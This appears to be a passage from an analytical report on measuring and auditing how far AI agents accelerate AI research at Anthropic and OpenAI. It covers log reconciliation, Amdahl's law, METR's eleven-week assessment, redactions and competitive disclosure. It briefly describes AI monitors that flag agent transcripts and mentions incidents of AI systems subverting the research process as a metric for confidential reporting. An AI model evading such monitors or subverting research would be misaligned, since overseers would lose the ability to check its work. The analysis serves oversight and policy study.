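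The assumed speed is the weak point. The number of tokens a GPU handles per second depends on the size of the model, how many requests it processes at once, and above all how many tokens come from the cache. The same work needs 11,574 GPUs at 1,000 tokens a second, but 1,157 at 10,000. With a range that wide, only absurd claims would fail the check. An auditor can narrow it by replaying a random sample of logged requests on a known number of chips and timing them. If that fixes the speed to within 30%, the auditor could detect a claim exaggerated by 100%, but not one exaggerated by about 30%.

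False figures are harder to detect at a large company. If a developer has 500,000 GPUs, 4,630 are less than 1% of the total, and a site's electricity bill isn't precise enough to show whether they were running agents or something else. The auditor then needs an account of the whole fleet, including idle chips, with categories that add up to the number of chips suppliers delivered. Any hours the developer invents for agents must then come out of another category, where someone else may notice they are missing. Developers that own their data centres have no cloud invoices for most of this use, so the only outside evidence is chip purchases and electricity.

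Outages and holidays offer a further check. In July, OpenAI shut down part of its training system, which sharply reduced the compute going to reinforcement learning. A genuine record of experiments from those weeks should show a dip on the same dates, and so should the electricity use of the chips involved if they were idle. An invented series that rose smoothly would lack the dip, so someone falsifying the figures later would have to remember every outage and holiday and reproduce its effect in each record.

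| What the company does | Does reconciliation catch it? | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Adds tokens or runs that never existed | Yes, if there are enough of them | Too few chips and too little electricity |
| Deletes agent usage from the gateway log | Yes, if there is enough of it | Chips that were busy for no recorded reason |
| Runs experiments on an unlogged cluster | Yes, if the auditor sees all invoices | Payments with no matching jobs |
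| Has agents do filler | No | Transcripts of the agents' work |
| Sends people's jobs through agents | No | Requests and messages from before the launch |
| Changes what counts as the AI's work | No | The old and new definitions |

Filler work escapes detection because it really uses the chips, so all the records match. Changed definitions also escape detection. For example, a new rule for deciding who designed an experiment doesn't change the number of chips or hours used, and invoices and electricity meters record only those quantities.

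Definitions therefore need other checks. When a company changes a rule, it can report an overlapping period under both versions, as it would when changing the judge model. Delaney and colleagues want risk reports to include a technical annex with the prompts and scoring criteria behind each evaluation. They also want developers to explain any kind of evidence they leave out, because readers otherwise can't distinguish a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. Having to explain omissions would make it harder for a company to publish only its five best figures out of twenty. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could contract outside organisations to collect the data under a standard protocol, so that the company that benefits from a definition doesn't choose it.

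### Legal exposure

Courts and regulators can raise *L*, the cost of exposure. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, as AP reported. US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about facts a reasonable investor would consider important. The law also covers private share sales, but a listed company has many more shareholders who can sue, and they can use its share price to calculate their losses. If Anthropic told investors that AI did far more of its research than its logs supported, and the share price fell when the truth came out, those logs could become evidence in court.

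The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce US consumer protection law against both listed and private companies. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas reportedly concern safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies rather than research automation. But the FTC can also act against deceptive advertising, which could include a false automation figure in a sales pitch for coding agents.

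Understating usage also carries legal risk. California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that deleted records of agent usage to make a model look less capable in a risk report would struggle to claim that exception.

The law offers the least protection against redefinition. A company that publishes an unusual definition next to its figure has told readers what they need to know, even if few read the definition. Changing the definition without saying so is legally riskier, because a true number can still mislead readers who compare it with last year's.

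Liability also depends on how specific a statement is. Courts often treat vague optimism, such as "AI is transforming our research", as something no reasonable investor would rely on. But "agents designed 30% of our experiments in October" is either true or false under a given definition, so a company could be held liable if it is false. That risk makes the specific figure more believable, and it also gives a cautious company a reason to publish the vague sentence instead.

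## From work performed to faster research

An outsider who has confirmed every entry in a developer's logs knows how much work the agents did. It is harder to tell whether that work made the next model arrive sooner, because agents may speed up tasks that weren't delaying the research. The relevant measure is research acceleration, the rate at which models improve divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. If a company's models improve as much in six months as they used to in a year, its research acceleration is 2.

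### When only part of the work gets faster

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, 40 of them spent coding, and agents make the coding ten times faster. The coding takes 4 hours and everything else still takes 60, so the project takes 64. The researcher finishes projects only 100/64 = 1.56 times as fast.

In general, let *f* be the share of the time that the faster part used to take, and *s* the factor by which it has sped up. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*, so the overall speedup is

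$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers that split a task among several processors. With *f* = 0.4, even instant coding would raise the overall speedup only to 1/0.6 = 1.67. Modestly speeding up another stage as well would help more than making coding instant. If analysis of results had taken 15 of the 100 hours, and agents made coding ten times faster and analysis three times faster, the project would take 54 hours, a speedup of 1.85.

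Amdahl's law assumes that every project still needs the same mix of work. On that assumption, code output can't grow faster than the number of finished projects, which grows by a factor of 1.56 in the example. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code, so the mix must have changed. For instance, researchers can now build and test three versions of an idea instead of spending longer deciding which one to build.

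Economists describe this flexibility with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. At σ = 0, two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher σ is, the more easily one input can replace the other. Kwa used the eightfold rise in code to estimate σ between coding and the rest of a researcher's work. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and σ were 0, code output could at most double, however fast coding became. If σ were 0.3, an eightfold rise would require coding to be about 114 times faster and researchers to spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds that implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

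Padding weakens this inference but probably doesn't overturn it. Three quarters of the new lines would have to be worthless to bring an eightfold rise down to twofold. A company could check the result against its staff's calendars. If researchers spend the same share of their time on coding as they did before AI, σ is close to 1. A large fall in that share would point to a lower value.

### Labour and computing power

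Researchers who work faster still have to wait for chips. An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but a training run that takes a week still takes a week. A standard way to represent this is a production function, a formula that gives output from the amounts of each input:

$$R = \left[\alpha L^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) K^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

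Here *L* is research labour, including the help people get from AI, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *R* is the research done per month, each as a multiple of its earlier level. The weight α reflects how much labour matters, and σ is now the elasticity between labour and compute, which could be quite different from Kwa's. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function *R* = *L*^α *K*^(1−α).

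The table gives *R* when labour speeds up and experimental compute stays the same, with α = 0.55.

| σ | Labour 4 times faster | Labour 10 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 1.98 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 2.14 | 3.55 | None |
| 2 | 2.40 | 4.79 | None |

σ makes only a moderate difference when the speedup of labour is small, but it is decisive when the speedup is large. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps research however good the agents become.

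The evidence about σ is thin. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on four AI developers between 2014 and 2024. They found that labour and compute were substitutes in one version of their model, but complements in another that accounted for the need to scale up experiments along with the leading models. If the two are complements, more of one is of little use without more of the other. Developers have usually hired people and bought chips at the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

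Redwood Research thinks σ is near 1, at least while neither input grows more than about thirtyfold, and puts the exponent on labour at 0.55. If employees work four times as fast and have the same compute, research then goes about 2.15 times as fast. Models also improve because developers spend more on training them, which faster researchers do nothing to change. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which gives

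$$\text{acceleration} = \tfrac{2}{3} L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

A fourfold speedup of labour therefore makes models improve about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling their rate of improvement requires a 5.3-fold speedup. The exponent is a guess, and Redwood Research finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling the rate would require a 3.7-fold speedup at 0.7 and a 21-fold speedup at 0.3.

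*L* is what Redwood Research calls serial labour acceleration. A value of 4 means the company would be equally happy with staff who had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Such a speedup is worth much more than four times as many staff, because larger groups need more coordination. It is also worth more than doing this week's tasks four times as fast, since people choose some of those tasks only because AI has made them easy.

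### Putting models on one scale

Measuring acceleration directly requires a scale on which models improve. Single benchmarks make poor scales because models soon reach the top of them. A capability index combines many benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, designed by Epoch AI, does so by assuming that model *m* will answer this share of benchmark *b* correctly:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

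*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A program finds the values that best fit a large table of known scores. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that were scored on both benchmarks.

A benchmark that is too easy contributes little to the estimate. If *a* is 0.1 and a model's capability equals the difficulty, ten more points of capability raise its score from 50% to 73%. If the model is 30 points above the difficulty, the same gain raises its score from 95% to 98%, a change that noise can easily hide. This problem is growing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a review of METR's tests of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

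To say that progress on such an index has doubled, one compares the slope of the line through recent models with the slope through earlier ones. This comparison is valid only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which the scores alone don't guarantee.

The model capability score in OpenAI's November report describes the models themselves, so it is a more direct measure of progress than the report's counts of experiments and lines of code. But it can't be compared point for point with Anthropic's index, because a ratio of slopes depends on the choice of benchmarks and how their difficulty was modelled.

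An index can also rise faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to each of four capability metrics and compared how well they predicted data held back from the fit. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People could have developed this technique without help from AI agents.

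### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt so far to measure research acceleration from the inside. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held the fifteen or so interviews and reviewed records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR's own list, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes metrics from pre-training and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

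Brinsa reports that METR controlled its own methods and conclusions and got more access than it had expected. But Anthropic could decline individual requests and redact what METR published. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free tokens. One team member had talked to Anthropic about a job and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

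The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
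| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, and according to Brinsa most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The data alone are therefore compatible with hardly any acceleration. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

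It matters whether the index shows a faster trend or a single jump, and scores for unreleased models make a single jump less likely. Claude Mythos Preview scored well above earlier models, so a reader who saw only the public models could conclude that Anthropic had made one large step and then carried on as before. Mowshowitz notes that adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

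To test this, the forum commenter dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits the data quite well. Starting the steeper trend ten weeks later, to allow researchers time to learn to use a new model, raises the figure to 1.69. These are informal fits to about a year of models, but they show that the data are also consistent with a smaller lasting change. dprkay guesses that the rate was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2 times.

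Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a result that can be graded. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement also drew on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so readers can check only the part that comes from AECI.

METR also collected results from informal Slack polls, which it treated as very loose evidence. Anthropic's staff voted with emoji on how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their own work, and the October average was about twelvefold. Under Redwood Research's formula, a true twelvefold speedup of labour would make models improve about 2.9 times as fast. Either the staff overestimated, or they were thinking of the tasks they now do rather than everything they do, or labour matters less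 than the formula assumes.

### Separating AI from other causes

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level. METR thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

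Usage logs are of limited help with this question because agent-workdays and code shares rose steeply through 2026 along with many other things at Anthropic. The useful records were those that would have looked different if something other than AI were responsible.

| Other explanation | Record that bears on it | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs grew faster than before | Training compute over time | Not the cause |
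| Anthropic hired more researchers | Headcount and interviews | Possibly a part of the cause |
| One unusually large model lifted the index | Scores and internal release dates of unreleased models | A lasting change is more plausible |
| Anthropic tuned its models to the benchmarks | Scores of other developers' models | Unresolved |

The records of training compute were the clearest evidence about the cause of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Compute did grow, but the earlier trend already includes steady growth, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up. If training compute kept contributing its usual amount, one third of the earlier rate of progress, as Redwood Research assumes, algorithms must have improved 2.5 times as fast as before for overall progress to double.

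The same reasoning applies to hiring. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by 1.5 to 2 times a year. Suppose growth at Anthropic rose from 1.5-fold to twofold a year. After a year, Anthropic would have a third more researchers than on the old trend. Even if adding those researchers helped as much as making the existing staff a third faster, Redwood Research's formula would give an acceleration of only 1.11-fold. Doubling the rate of progress would have required more than five times as many researchers as on the old trend.

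Some Anthropic staff nevertheless give hiring more weight. Besides the employee who thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, dprkay finds one other among the eleven researchers quoted by METR who named it as one of the two biggest. A third favoured a different non-AI cause, which Anthropic redacted. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup was due to AI. A few excellent recruits could also matter more than headcount or payroll records would show.

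METR also dated each unreleased model by the day most employees got access to it. This puts internal models on the same timeline as public ones and helps show which work a model could have sped up, since it can't have sped up work that was finished before anyone could use it. Training takes months, so the models that appeared in late 2025 came mostly from research done with much weaker AI tools. That fits METR's view that other factors mattered more at the start.

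One gap is how much compute went to experiments rather than training. If Anthropic greatly increased its experimental compute per researcher in 2026, research would have sped up even with the same agents. The job scheduler's log could show whether that increase happened, provided the company didn't change its categories during that period.

METR's estimate is also evidence about σ. With σ = 0.5 and the other assumptions used above, even infinitely fast labour could make models improve only 1.81 times as fast. METR's figures put AI's effect at almost exactly that limit. So if METR is roughly right, and experimental compute stayed on trend, labour and compute probably substitute for each other better than σ = 0.5 implies, though this conclusion is only as reliable as the 80% guess.

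### Anthropic and the factor of 2

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the rate of progress as a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to compute or other inputs.

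In April, Anthropic said AI's contribution was well short of a sustained doubling and was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. Anthropic went further in its August risk report, saying that AI was making internal research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa quotes it. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the comparison was with how fast the work would go without AI.

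METR also read the private version of that report, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

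The public sentence accurately described Anthropic's central estimate, but readers would hardly guess from it that the company considered the opposite plausible. An estimate of 1.97 is not meaningfully below 2 when the error bars are as wide as those in METR's work.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

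Some of this disagreement comes from using different baselines. METR's twofold figure compares Anthropic's progress with its own past, while the August statement compared it with what progress would be now without AI. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would now run at 1.2 times the old rate. METR's comparison would then give 2 and Anthropic's would give 2/1.2, or about 1.67, so both statements would hold. The result also depends on which past period is used. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the fastest earlier rate was 20% above METR's baseline, a doubling by METR's measure is an acceleration of only about 1.67 by the policy's, which uses that fastest rate as its baseline.

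### How much faster the researchers must be

Forecasters disagree most about how much more productive researchers would have to be for models to improve twice as fast. In April, Anthropic estimated that this would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, ten times the fourfold gain its staff had reported. Redwood Research was very sceptical, because its own formula implies that a fortyfold speedup of labour would make models improve more than five times as fast. For that speedup to produce only a doubling, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the model behind its estimate or let a third party review it.

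Other estimates are far below forty, though the quantities they estimate differ slightly. Redwood Research interprets the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring about an eightfold speedup. Kwa, who applies the exponent of 0.55 to research alone and leaves out training compute, gets 3.5.

Cotra works backwards from METR's result. To double overall progress, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 because both the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the speedup of labour is the square of that figure, or between 4 and 9.

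Cotra then adds a reason why the speedup must keep growing. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. A common way to write this is

$$\text{rate of progress} = c\,\frac{R}{A^{\varphi}}$$

where *A* is the level that algorithms have reached, *c* is a constant and φ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. For the rate to stay the same, research effort *R* has to grow along with *A*. Hiring and new chips used to provide that growth. When progress doubles, ideas get harder twice as fast, and AI has to make up the difference.

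As an illustration with invented numbers and φ = 1, suppose algorithms used to become three times as efficient each year, and research effort tripled each year to sustain that pace. At double the rate, algorithms become nine times as efficient each year. AI has to double the research effort at first, which takes a fourfold speedup of labour if labour and compute matter equally. After six months it has to multiply the effort by 3.5, which takes a twelvefold speedup. Using similar reasoning, Cotra estimates a present speedup of perhaps tenfold and notes that this is close to the twelvefold average in the staff polls.

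The match is suggestive, but both numbers are weak. The tenfold figure depends on assumptions that nobody has measured well, and the polls asked about personal speed. Redwood Research had estimated in the spring that AI was speeding up Anthropic's staff by about 1.55 times, which gives an acceleration of 1.18 by Redwood's formula. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, had expected an acceleration of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's estimate greatly surprised people who had thought about the question in detail.

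### Ceilings and feedback

The acceleration could compound through recursive self-improvement, in which better models help researchers produce still better models sooner. Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reaches a similar date and sees no clear bottleneck. Todd extrapolates Anthropic's automation index and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with the index plausibly nearing full automation by the end of that year.

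Under Amdahl's law, "near full" automation could speed up research far less than "full" automation. If AI made 90% of research instant and people did the remaining 10% at their old speed, research would go at most ten times as fast. At 99%, the limit is a hundred times. The index gives no special weight to the last few tasks, which are probably the hardest to automate and could limit the speed of research overall. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

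People who stress bottlenecks also point to inputs that agents can't supply. Brinsa notes that an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up can still wait for a training run. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already uses so much of training compute that its share may be impossible to double again. Spending on agents also can't double every month for long. Even if usage by the heaviest users at OpenAI costs the company a tenth of the public price, dprkay expects the bill to double only a few more times before it becomes untenable.

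Progress can still speed up when a bottleneck slows the loop. Kwa notes that compute has been tripling every year, which by itself raises research effort about 1.6-fold a year with an exponent of 0.45 on compute. If compute grew eightfold over two years while labour became 3.5 times as fast, research effort would be 5.1 times as high. Ideas getting harder to find would offset some of that increase, but nobody has a good measurement of how much. Anthropic showed METR its analysis of bottlenecks but removed the details from the public report.

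## What each figure tells rivals

Anthropic has said why it removed such details, describing its redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Competitors read these reports, and a company that publishes its internal records can incur a *proprietary cost*, the loss it suffers when rivals use information it has disclosed.

How much a company is harmed by publishing a figure depends on what its rivals would have done otherwise. The figure does no harm if rivals already knew it or wouldn't change their plans because of it. But suppose a rival must choose between two training methods that look equally promising, and the wrong choice would waste $200 million. If the figure raises the rival's chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 80%, its expected waste falls from $100 million to $40 million. The publisher may then lose customers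 when the rival's model arrives sooner, though it doesn't lose the $60 million that the rival saves.

Helping competitors can also harm the public. Anthropic's chief executive has called for slower AI development, and if he is right, giving other developers a shortcut makes matters worse. Keeping a fact secret can prevent both this harm and lost sales, so outsiders can't easily tell which one a company is trying to prevent.

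### What a competitor could work out

A detailed compute split is probably the most revealing of the records. If a developer raised the share of its research compute that goes to reinforcement learning from 10% to 30% within a quarter, competitors would conclude that its researchers had found something that works. Frequent figures would also reveal the timing of large training runs. Suppose a developer with 200,000 research chips reports that the share used for pre-training jumped from 10% to 60%, then fell back ten weeks later. The extra 100,000 chips ran for about 168 million GPU-hours. At the chip speed used earlier and a utilisation of 30%, that is about 1.8 × 10²⁶ calculations. A competitor could use that number to guess the size of the new model and prepare for its release.

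A competitor could use the share of chips that serve customers to judge whether a developer has spare capacity. If the developer had none, the competitor could cut prices at that moment, since the developer couldn't take on the customers it would gain by matching the cut. Anthropic's published split reveals little about this, because it covers a single week and concerns safety research.

Agent usage reveals how much inference a company can spare for its own staff and how much it thinks the tools are worth. Two days after OpenAI published its August figures, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, put the inference bill at up to $2.5 million per researcher per year. That is roughly 365 days of usage at $7,000 a day, the figure for a researcher at the 90th percentile. Over 250 working days, the total would be $1.75 million.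 Both totals use public prices, so they don't reveal OpenAI's own costs.

A competitor probably cares less about exactly how much OpenAI spends than about its willingness to spend it. OpenAI let its median researcher's usage quadruple in two months, so it presumably believes the agents are worth the money, and a competitor can copy the budget without first running its own trial. That would be risky because staff at other companies have inflated their usage to rank higher on a leaderboard.

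Experiment counts indicate the scale of research. OpenAI has published only the trend in experiments per active experimenter, not the total. If it also published the total and the compute used, competitors could calculate the size of the average experiment, which might help them more than the count. A developer that gets reliable results from experiments a tenth as large as everyone else's has found a way to save a lot of money, and others would try to do the same.

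The share of merged code that AI writes reveals very little to rivals. Every leading developer has coding agents and can measure its own share. A rival that learned a competitor's share was 90% still wouldn't know what the code does or how well the models train. A breakdown by project would be more sensitive, because a burst of code in one area suggests a new product or method.

Task ratings can show rivals which stages of research can be handed to agents. A competitor that saw the success rates Udinmwen reports might let agents check its training runs and keep people on complex inference code. That could save it months of trial and error, provided its own models are about as good as OpenAI's. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI reports a success rate for each task category, using the same task list as Anthropic's index, while Anthropic has published automation levels only as aggregate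 shares.

### From a monitoring statistic to a number of chips

A company can publish ratios to avoid revealing totals, but a second figure can let rivals calculate them. Anthropic uses AI monitors to read the transcripts of its agents' work. It has reported that they flag one or two transcripts per thousand, and elsewhere that they flag about 100,000 a week. Pistillo and colleagues divide the weekly count by the rate and get 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

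Rivals can use a third published figure, thirty thousand agents running around the clock, to estimate how long a transcript lasts. Together, that many agents run for about 302 million minutes a week. If the count is a weekly average and covers the same platform, the average transcript lasts between three and six minutes.

To estimate the hardware behind these transcripts, a competitor needs to know how much chip time each one takes. It can measure this on its own agents. Suppose its average is three minutes of one chip's time, and it thinks that Anthropic's could be anywhere from a third of that to three times as much. A week has 10,080 minutes, so

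$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{transcripts per week} \times \text{chip-minutes per transcript}}{10{,}080}$$

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts per week | 50 million | 75 million | 100 million |
| Chip-minutes per transcript | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| **Chips in constant use** | **5,000** | **22,000** | **89,000** |

The highest estimate is eighteen times the lowest, so the range is too wide to reveal Anthropic's inference capacity. But a competitor could still use it to judge whether internal agents were taking compute that Anthropic's customers needed. At $2 per GPU-hour, the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter would rent about 2.3 million chips, and even the high estimate is only about 4% of that. The competitor could be fairly confident that the agents on this platform were not displacing customers, although the experiments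 they launch would use additional chips.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the chip time per transcript, and OpenAI has published figures that would help reduce it. When it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, about 10,000 of its agents produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, as Pistillo and colleagues also report. That is about 148,000 tokens per agent-hour, or 41 a second. At that pace, a transcript of three to six minutes would contain roughly 7,000 to 15,000 tokens. The competitor could measure how long its own chips take to run sessions with that many tokens. Anthropic's sessions may contain fewer tokens, since its agents often wait for people.

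None of the companies set out to publish the number of chips their agents use. One key input was a safety statistic that seemed harmless by itself. A company therefore has to judge each new figure together with everything it and others have already published, and it can't know what others will publish next.

### What METR saw and could not publish

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of what a developer will let the public see. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but could not share most of the evidence it found most informative. Some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

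METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had to leave out key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Here each omitted item appears next to the closest thing METR published.

| Subject | What METR published | What METR could not describe |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Growth in benchmark scores, with unreleased models included | Key intermediate measures |
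| Causes | Faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Limits | AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions alone to the most important parts of training | Details of bottlenecks |
| Future | Researchers see "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon | Details of forecasts |

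The published findings are mostly about results, and most of the missing ones concern how Anthropic gets them. METR also did not give separate acceleration figures for the stages of training. With those figures, a competitor would know where to put its own agents first.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy as responsible scaling officer, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. According to Brinsa, who cites AP, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he defended them on the grounds that the missing details have commercial value and might help competitors speed up their own research. METR recorded Anthropic's reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much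 more than would be ideal."

The British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade then asked Anthropic for the missing parts in a letter from its chair, Liam Byrne, on November 27. On December 4, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

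### Were the redactions justified?

Competitors would want what Anthropic removed. If its estimates of algorithmic progress showed that one change to training had produced half of the gains in a year, every other developer would know to investigate that change. An analysis of bottlenecks would be nearly as useful, because it would show which problems to solve first.

If Anthropic had not had the right to redact, it might have shown METR much less. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the report would not have been possible otherwise. The terms also let METR publish unwelcome conclusions and warn readers when those conclusions rested on hidden evidence, and METR did both. This limited how far Anthropic could use secrecy to protect its reputation.

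The main objection is that Anthropic alone decided what was too sensitive. It has an interest in the result, and nobody who could see the evidence had the power to overrule it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may object less than it should, and readers can't tell whether it has.

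Fear of helping competitors explains some of Anthropic's decisions better than others, and it doesn't easily explain why the company dropped METR's planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR could have published only whether Anthropic's own figures were right, and competitors would have learned almost nothing.

The refusal to the Commons committee is debatable too. Members of parliament don't train models, though a leak is possible, and committees publish much of the evidence they receive, as this one did with White's letter. But White didn't offer a private reading or a less detailed summary in the letter, and either would have reduced that risk. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should demand the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it.

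On balance, Anthropic had good reason to keep estimates of algorithmic progress out of a public document, but a weaker reason to withhold them from everyone outside the company except METR.

It is also uncertain how much the redacted evidence would settle. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it has a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to publish. That is plausible, since METR's staff found the redacted material more informative than the rest. But METR also wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were still very uncertain. Publishing everything would probably have started a better-informed argument about the twofold estimate, and might have moved some readers further from that figure.

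### Does better evidence always cost more?

Chan and colleagues consider each metric's sensitivity along with its other properties. They cite commercial sensitivity and individual privacy as reasons to show certain metrics only to a select group, such as auditors or key officials. Their candidates for confidential reporting to governments are the distribution of compute, the capital share of research spending, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the research process.

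Competitors and other outsiders can already estimate a rough compute split from public sources. The split is sensitive when it gives exact shares for recent dates.

These recommendations suggest that the figures most useful as evidence are also the most damaging to disclose. To test this, the next table uses the cost of inflating a figure with filler as a rough guide to its strength as evidence.

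| Figure | Price of inflating it | Value to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed compute split | High | High |
| Agent usage | Moderate | Moderate |
| Number of experiments | Low | Low, unless their size is known |
| AI share of merged code | Very low | Very low |
| Automation ratings for each task | Almost nothing | Moderate to high |

The first four rows fit the pattern because auditors and competitors need the same details. An auditor needs totals, dates and categories to reconcile a figure with other records, and a competitor needs them to work out what the company is doing. A percentage of code without those details is of little use to either.

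METR's experience fits too, because the evidence it found most informative was largely what Anthropic refused to publish. But this is only one case, and METR was looking for signs of faster progress. An evaluator who only wanted to know what share of the work agents do might have found the less sensitive records enough.

Ratings of individual tasks are an exception. They are soft evidence, but a competitor may still find them valuable because it can test them more easily than a regulator can. If it reads that agents can monitor training runs, it can try this on one of its own runs and know within days whether it works.

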